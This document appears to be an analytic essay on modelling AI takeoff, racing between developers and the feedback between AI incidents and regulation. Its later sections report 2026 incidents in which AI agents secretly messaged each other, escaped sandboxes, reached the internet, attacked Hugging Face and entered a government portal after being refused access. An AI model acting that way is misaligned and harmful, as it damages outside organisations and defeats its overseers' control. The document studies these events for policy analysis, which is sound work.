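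The finding that the loop is too weak is tentative. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose". They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

More direct measures show that developers use AI heavily, but not how much faster they make discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues use two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. The second figure is more relevant because choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code.

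Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Spending is an input, and the increase could produce little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robots can reach only the low branches, they pick quickly for a while and then run out of apples they can reach, no matter how many robots the owner buys.

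### Regulation inside the simulations

Three simulations model the feedback loop differently. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach particular milestones. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, studies what happens when AI takes over AI research.

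| Simulation | Main inputs | Main outputs | Some omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Investment, chip and software efficiency, computing power needed to automate all work | Economic growth, share of work automated | Competition between developers, shortages of data |
| AI Futures Project | Computing power, coding ability, research judgment | Dates of milestones, speed of takeoff | Automation of chip production, separate data limits |
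| Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up, returns to research, distance to software's limits, gains from parallel work | Speed and size of software improvements | Growth in computing power |

In *GATE*, AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. A planner then invests some of the extra output in chips and in hardware and software research. Efficiency grows more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. When it is halfway there in orders of magnitude, it grows half as fast as it otherwise would. It also costs disproportionately more to expand the chip supply quickly.

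A user of GATE can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but these policies don't respond to events in the simulation. An optional setting lets the planner learn during the run how much work AI can automate and adjust its investments. The planner never learns how dangerous AI is, because the model contains no incidents or catastrophes. In the basic version, a cap can only look harmful because the planner already chooses the best investments and there is no disaster to prevent. GATE can help estimate what a fixed cap would cost, but not whether the added safety would be worth that cost.

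The AI Futures Project divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then develops research taste (the judgment to choose experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Better coding matters less over time because computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In other simulations, the acceleration dies down until developers get more computing power.

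The predicted date of automated coding depends heavily on how quickly AI progresses on METR's measure, the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task would take a human. If this length doubles every five months, ten doublings take 50 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 33 months, and if each takes 10% more, about 80. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity. Changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier or harder could move that model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

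The forecasts have also shifted a lot. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's timelines only slightly.

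None of the three stages includes a government or an incident. An analyst could represent a planned pause by entering slower growth in computing power, but nothing that happened in the run would trigger it. The four main parameters in Davidson and Houlden don't represent regulation either. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) recommends monitoring for early signs of an explosion and putting safeguards in place before automating AI research. The paper discusses these measures separately from the acceleration, so a reader has to judge whether there would be time for them.

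Political reactions can already affect one of the inputs, computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. They discuss this as a barrier to acceleration, but their equations don't include it. If faster AI progress provokes more opposition, and that opposition limits computing power, the value of s depends partly on politics.

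### The time left to respond

A static network often treats "governments respond in time" as a separate premise with its own probability. In a simulation of takeoff, the process that makes AI dangerous also determines how much time governments have to respond.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at the tenth doubling in the earlier example, and that a warning shot happens just after the sixth. Governments then have less than seven months left if experiments grow with efficiency, but more than four years if experiments stay fixed. A law that takes a year to pass arrives in time only in the second case, even though the warning shot happens at the same level of efficiency in both.

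The fast case is probably also more dangerous if the law is late, because developers have less time to test each new system. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about sudden increases in capability. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the law is late only in the fast one. Suppose also that a late law would mean a 40% chance of catastrophe in the fast case and 10% in the slow case, while a law that arrives in time prevents catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 50% times 40%, or 20%. An analyst who treated the law's timing as independent of which case occurs would instead multiply a 50% chance of a late law by an average danger of 25%, and get 12.5%.

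In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated a 30% chance that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single probability that governments respond in time would have to average over these possible timelines.

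Adding an arrow from "fast takeoff" to "governments respond in time" would correct the 12.5% forecast, but it still wouldn't represent a response that changes the takeoff. In the accelerating case, the tenth doubling arrives after 31 months. If governments freeze computing power for experiments after the second doubling, about 11 months in, the tenth arrives after 64 months. If they wait until after the sixth doubling, it arrives after 35 months. A rule triggered by the first signs of acceleration could therefore delay the tenth doubling by over two years more than an identical rule triggered by a serious incident, but it would also be more likely to restrict research during a growth spurt that was about to end by itself.

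## Racing in game theory, simulated populations and played exercises

Freezing one developer's experiments may also change what its rivals do. They might hurry to take the lead, or relax because they no longer fear falling behind. In *GATE*, a single planner controls the whole economy and so has no rivals.

Rivalry between AI developers is an unusual feedback loop because each developer can respond to what it expects a rival to do. If a developer thinks its rival will skip safety tests this year, it may skip its own this year too, and the rival may be reasoning in the same way. Governments respond to an incident after it happens, so a modeller can put the incident in one time slice and the law in the next. Shorter time slices don't help with the developers' choices, because neither choice comes first.

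Game theorists deal with this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own. Finding one is much like solving simultaneous equations for supply and demand, except that the equations come from what each side wants. If a policy changes the incentives, the modeller can calculate the new reactions instead of asking an expert to guess them, though the answer is only as good as the assumed incentives.

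### A race between two teams

The best-known game of this kind for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

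A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

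s × e / μ = 1/2, so s = μ / (2e)

If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, although each would expect 0.5 if both chose full safety.

Firms can't stay at full safety because each would gain by cutting a little. If a rival's safety level is 1, a firm's best reply is about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, then 0.62 and 0.57, and the replies approach 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same. Solving for the equilibrium gives the end point of this process without modelling each step as a separate time slice.

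### More teams and more information

When n teams know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(n × e), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e × (n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. This level is the leader's advantage divided by e, so a close race is dangerous. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

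| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster in every column, and extra teams generally increase it. The one exception Armstrong and colleagues found is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then be safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats several others. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

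Surprisingly, ignorance about capability is safest in the model. This isn't an argument against reporting incidents or publishing safety tests, which share a different kind of information. The ranking of the other two columns, private and public information, is fragile because the model assumes that the slightest lead decides the race. If small leads mattered less, public information would usually be safer than private information.

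### Safety gains that haste cancels

If researchers share with everyone a discovery that makes every AI system safer, rival companies may use it to take more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of Robert Trager and colleagues' model of this problem. In the model, companies can accept more risk in exchange for a more capable system, and competition can make them give up the entire safety gain.

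The two-team race shows how this works. Take the version with no information about capabilities, where μ and e are both 1, and add one of four invented discoveries:

| Discovery | Safety level each team chooses | Risk if teams stayed at 0.5 | Risk after teams react |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Adds 20 points to the chance of success | 0.30 | 30% | 50% |
| Adds 60 points to the chance of success | 0 | 0% | 40% |
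| Prevents 30% of disasters | 0.07 | 35% | 65% |
| Prevents 60% of disasters | 0 | 20% | 40% |

The 20-point discovery does not lower the final overall risk. Both teams receive it, so their incentives to undercut each other do not change, and they cut precautions until the risk is back to 50%. With the 60-point discovery, they run out of precautions to cut, so some of the benefit remains.

Haste can cancel the whole gain from a safety discovery while the teams still have precautions to give up, but only part of it once they have none left. If they were taking no precautions to begin with, the discovery has its full effect. Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when companies don't care about safety. Modeling Cooperation describes the point where no precautions are left as a "performance boundary", where pushing for more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. The boundary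 could move if the discovery helps researchers build more powerful systems.

The safety discovery that prevents 30% of disasters makes the race more dangerous, because each cut in precautions now adds less risk and the team loses less by making it. Modeling Cooperation considers this reversal highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins.

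*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines states racing to deploy a risky technology. It concludes that if the competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer will have a weakened or even reversed effect.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Losing is e times as bad as a disaster, so it should deploy if

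d < e × (p + d)

With e = 0.4, p = 20% and d = 20%, the state waits, since 20% is more than 16%. If researchers halve the danger to 10%, the right-hand side falls to 12% and the state deploys, which raises the risk of disaster from zero to 10%. With an enmity of 0.6, the state would have deployed anyway, and the same improvement would have cut the risk from 20% to 10%.

The formula also helps explain which states take the risk. With an enmity of 0.6 and a 10% chance of disaster, a state with a 20% chance of winning deploys, but one with a 5% chance doesn't. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that a highly hostile laggard cuts corners if it is fairly capable, and that its catching up then lowers the shared risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up. So keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could be more dangerous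 than letting it draw level.

### Simulated populations of developers

Real developers may not calculate an equilibrium. In evolutionary game theory, simulated players copy whoever is doing better, with occasional mistakes, and the modeller works out how common each behaviour becomes. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to pairs of AI developers drawn from a population of 100.

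Some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Regulation is simply a chance in each round that someone discovers unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

When the race is short, almost everything depends on the final prize. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and has a 60% chance of disaster. Setting the value of winning at the safe pace to 1 per round, a developer can expect to earn approximately:

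| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which unsafe behaviour spreads.

For a speed s and a chance of disaster p, safety is better for the pair if p > 1 − 1/s, but it spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues use these boundaries to divide short races into three zones. The figures are for a speed of 1.5:

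| Chance of disaster | What spreads | What is better for developers | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | None |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work | Helps |
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Harms |

In long races the final prize is far off and the gains from each round matter more, so safe developers and those that copy their rivals do well. Han and colleagues find that if the risk is low, developers can be too careful, and a policy would have to encourage risk-taking to raise average payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same distinction between short and long races. A static network with one table for the effect of regulation would have to average over these opposite results.

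The claim that regulation does harm needs care when applied to catastrophes, because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff and leaves out everyone else. If cutting corners tripled the speed of development, the lower boundary would be 67%, so a 60% chance of disaster would fall in the zone where regulation does harm. That might make sense if a company were risking only its own investment, but not if the disaster would kill its neighbours.

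The same group later looked for rules that do less damage when it is unclear which zone applies. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe work reduces beneficial innovation in the low-risk zone. Punishing only developers who have broken a voluntary commitment avoids this over-regulation and still greatly reduces unsafe work where it is harmful. This rule depends on developers being willing to make the commitment.

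### When both sides can hold back

With the same payoffs, greater danger can make cooperation easier. If the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%, a developer that is unsafe while its rival is safe earns 0.45, less than the 0.50 it gets by staying safe. If the rival is unsafe, the developer still earns more by being unsafe (0.225) than by being safe (0). There are now two equilibria, with both developers safe or both unsafe, and each one's choice depends on how much it trusts the other.

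Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, such as that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing risks a great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also consider how self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

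When the chance of disaster is 70%, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but a developer should choose safety only if it is more than 82% confident that its rival will too. Wrongly trusting the rival lowers the developer's payoff by 0.225, while wrongly distrusting it lowers the payoff by only 0.05. This is why unsafe work still spreads through the simulated population at that level of risk.

If the chance of disaster is 90%, the confidence needed falls to about 18%. A warning shot that convinced both sides the danger was this high could therefore make restraint possible even if they trusted each other no more than before. A discovery that made unsafe work less dangerous could make restraint harder. Both results depend on the two sides agreeing about the danger. If only one side believes the warning, it may hold back while the other races.

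States can also try to change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing because both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it.

### Language models as players

Regulators and users react to developers as well. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play all three roles and compared their choices with the predictions of evolutionary game theory. The language models trusted less and defected more than the theoretical players did.

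Incentives promoted effective regulation well when users trusted fully, but cooperation could deteriorate when trust was conditional. The researchers conclude that a reinforcing loop between users' trust and regulators' reputation is key.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a fourth player, the commentators who influence whether people trust AI. It also restates an earlier result that for regulation to be effective and development safe, users must base their trust on how effective the regulators are. This seems to conflict with the experiment where conditional trust did damage, perhaps because withdrawing trust gives a regulator a reason to improve only if trust can recover afterwards, and recovery is less likely when the players are pessimists.

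These experiments are weak evidence about human regulators. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* reports that the level at which trust emerges may depend on the choice of language model, which has no bearing on how a real parliament behaves. The models' training data probably also includes a great deal about prisoner's dilemmas. The results are more relevant to a future where companies and governments delegate such decisions to AI agents, whose pessimistic behaviour could then become part of the feedback loop.

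### Races played by people

Human players can invent moves that a modeller didn't think of. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

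Each turn represents two years, in which every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research among projects. Each team commits to its moves without seeing the others' and can keep some of its own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. At the most advanced level of technology, a dice roll usually helps determine whether the AI is safe.

The three lead facilitators separately listed the patterns they remembered and then grouped them in a session led by a co-author who hadn't run any games. They had filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games. Several of the patterns concern feedback:

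- Companies spent a lot of time telling governments that safety mattered, but often ignored it in their own research until near the end.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Those that acted strongly on safety early sometimes moved on to other goals, like the governments that let regulation lapse in the three-state example.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI.
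- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke it.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about AI risk. Some games included a pause before anyone had such a system, and those games often ended better.

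Turning these counts into probabilities would be a mistake. If the 43 games had been independent and fair tests, seeing no delays would suggest that the true chance of a delay was below about 7%. But the games shared the same rules, the same few facilitators and similar players, mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, who may have misjudged how Chinese leaders would behave. Players also faced no real danger from deploying dangerous AI in the last turn.

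Some patterns were partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. They also excluded games that used the "policy tree" of possible regulations they added in 2023, so the finding that government players struggled to invent good policies comes from games played without it.

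The games also cannot show which policy would have worked. To test inspections, for instance, the organisers would need to run many games and randomly assign groups to play with or without them. But the games can reveal causal links, such as theft, that all the race models above omit. Teams stole AI models or research secrets so often that one side's progress regularly became its rival's. Such theft could make a leader's hurry partly self-defeating.

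### Crediting a safety measure in a static network

The two teams' haste cancels the 20-point reduction in risk from the discovery, so the risk stays at 50%. A static network that holds their precautions fixed would wrongly show the risk falling to 30%.

A static network can also underestimate how much a measure reduces risk. Suppose the teams agree to share the benefits of AI, which lowers enmity from 1 to 0.5. The agreement doesn't make any system safer by itself, so a static network might show no reduction in risk. But both teams now choose full safety, and the risk falls from 50% to zero.

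An analyst can treat the rivals' reaction as a variable, as with governments' reactions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the teams keep their precautions after the 20-point discovery, a 30% chance that they cut them until the gain is gone, and a 20% chance that working on the discovery together leads them to agree on full safety. The risks in these cases are 30%, 50% and zero, so the weighted average is 30%.

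With these invented weights, the average matches the static forecast. If inspections prevented the teams from cutting their precautions, the average would fall to 24%. The static network would show no benefit from inspections, because it already assumes that nobody cuts precautions.

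## What happened after real AI incidents

No team in the role-playing games held back its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, but a real developer came closer to doing so in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and scrapped a planned release after its agents broke into other organisations' computers. Governments also reacted, but more slowly. For a modeller, the year provides one observation of the feedback loop between incidents and restraint.

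| Incident | Disclosure | Company response | Government response | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July | Shutdown of a training service on 20 July, then a two-week pause in some training | US "kill switch" bill on 23 July, still in committee on 26 November | Work resumes in stages under stricter controls |
| Anthropic models enter outside platforms during tests | July | Pause in some training | – | Partial resumption |
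| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | To the government on 10 September | Apology, live monitoring | Review in September, recommendations accepted on 10 November, bill planned for 2027 | – |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, September | September | Pause in training the most capable models | – | Training resumes on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short on staying within its authority | Late September | OpenAI scraps the release | – | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

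The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and searched for solutions to the test. OpenAI calls this a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) compares Anthropic's partial pause with OpenAI's.

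### The weeks before anyone reacted

OpenAI's agents were misbehaving weeks before a security incident on 5 July. They left their first message for each other on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. A team inside the company saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't understand what the agents were doing. Engineers rebuilt the affected software, and the agents were back online by 8 July.

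The alert that finally led to an investigation came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access and after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed the intrusion roughly ten days after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was responsible.

In the Medicare case, an agent researching public spending on medicines asked for data, was refused, and entered an old government portal anyway, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, though the government believes it didn't reach any personal data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the news then spread through Canberra.

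| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | |
| OpenAI notices | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the government | 10 September | 30 |
| News reaches the prime minister's office | 19 September | 9 |
| Government accepts the review's recommendations | 10 November | 52 |
| Government introduces a bill | 2027 | At least 52 |

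OpenAI sent its warning to a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day. The government could not have known about the breach for the first 84 of the 145 days between the breach and its decision. If OpenAI had detected and reported the breach within two days, and every later step had taken the same time, the decision would have come on 20 August.

That calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of prompt reporting. The delay was part of what angered the Australian government, which called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A company that promptly reported the copying of some aggregate statistics might have caused much less controversy, and no review. So quicker reporting could shorten the response but make a strong one less likely.

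Companies can greatly shorten their own part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that live monitoring had allowed OpenAI to report a different intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

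Australia's timetable for AI safety legislation has already slipped. In September a minister hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. By November, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government planned to introduce its legislation in 2027. The legislation would set up a regulator that can test models independently and impose large penalties.

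### How far AI moves during a delay

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the growth during a delay is

growth = 2^(delay in months / 4)

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 0.09 | 1.06 times |
| 84 days (Medicare breach to notification) | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| 145 days (Medicare breach to government decision) | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
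| 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times |

New Australian rules could plausibly take effect in December 2027, eighteen months after the Medicare breach. They would then apply to agents that can carry out tasks about 23 times as long as the agent involved in the breach could. This doesn't make the new agents 23 times as dangerous, but a lawmaker who treated the June breach as the typical case would be designing rules for a system several generations old.

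The table also shows that even if an 11-day pause had stopped all progress at every company, it would have offset only about an eighth of the growth during the 84 days before Australia heard about the breach.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI continued its research during its pauses. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and only for the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. On 7 August the company added restrictions on Astra, an upcoming model that appeared to have dangerous hacking abilities.

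OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power in these workloads. If their share was a, the increase elsewhere was 0.172 × (1 − a). This equalled 0.85 × 0.592 × a, so a is about 25%. Total computing power therefore fell by only about 2%.

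Recording the restrictions as "development slows" would be accurate for Astra but barely accurate for the company as a whole. The measurement covers one week and counts computing power, not discoveries, so it doesn't show that research progressed at the usual rate. Some of the redirected work may also have been useful for safety, since most of the computing power in Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went to runs that tested the new security measures.

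The September pause was broader but shorter. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

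OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on public statements would have thought that training was still on hold. The stricter controls stayed in place after the restart, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models now train without internet access. A model with one variable for restraint would not capture these controls, because it would treat the end of the pause as a return to the situation in July.

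It is harder to tell whether the models themselves became safer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so at a rate of 48%, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. These are the company's own figures, and developers may have trained the new model with this kind of failure in mind. Even zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authority.

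### Laws that came first

An AI law passed in the same year as an AI incident isn't necessarily a response to it. Illinois adopted its law on AI audits on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused it.

Several later proposals also have earlier origins. In November, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill's ideas to a framework the company published in June. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, grew out of another June draft. Even in Australia, parliament set up its AI committee in August, before the government knew about the Medicare breach. The committee cited the breach in October when it recommended placing independent experts inside AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent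 safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

An incident can still help an existing proposal. It might attract supporters, lead to an added reporting requirement or prompt a committee vote. To estimate that effect, a modeller would need to know how likely each proposal was to pass before the incident, but nobody recorded those probabilities.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the measure most likely to have been a direct response to an incident. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a reaction to the attack. The bill would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

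But the bill might not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and that it covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a modeller could truthfully set a "regulation" variable to "yes" even though the risk of a similar attack had stayed the same.

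Events other than the incidents may also have prompted political action on AI. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill. There was also an election in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines fear of rogue agents with complaints about electricity bills.

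If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the Hugging Face attack will be one of at least four plausible reasons. Another is that the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two more: a new cross-party caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, and a controversy over Nvidia's chip exports to China that led to separate calls for legislation.

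### Pressure to keep going

Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, months before any of these incidents became public. A company that pauses while its rivals carry on can fall behind, so the removal fits the theory of racing. But a company might also drop such a pledge because it had come to think that pauses do little good.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said it would make sense to pace development, and both had paused some training. This is roughly what the race models predict when both sides come to believe the danger is real. But it isn't clear that either company's restraint depended on the other's, and neither company kept it up for long.

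The pressure to release new products also continued. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a heated battle for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after scrapping its predecessor, and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. It advertised the model as better than Anthropic's strongest at a fraction of the cost. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI did give up a release it could have sold. But outsiders can't tell whether a company ended a pause because it had finished the repairs or because of a rival.

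In Washington, concern about global competition worked against regulation. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes President Trump as resisting anything that might hold back an industry he considers critical for that competition. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The same month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. By December, members of Congress still hadn't agreed on the main contents of a federal law, even though 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

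The accord doesn't fit a variable whose only values are "regulated" and "unregulated". It could reduce the risk as much as a weak law would if companies keep their promises, but it could also make a binding law seem less urgent.

### Whether warning shots work

Optimists about warning shots expect people to correct their mistakes once they have been frightened. Some events in 2026 support this view. OpenAI tightened its security even though this considerably hampered its research, and Australia promised a regulator two months after learning of a breach.

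Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expect incidents to prompt much less action. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warning signs are usually ambiguous and that people get used to them. If an AI system is too weak to do harm when it fails, people can dismiss it. After a real disaster, companies might claim that they need to build better AI faster to defend against harmful AI.

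The supplement's main example is COVID-19. Whatever the pandemic's origin, the possibility of a laboratory leak could have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. But such research continued largely unhindered, and the subject became more political. In another of its examples, the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, a largely unrelated country, because some officials already wanted to.

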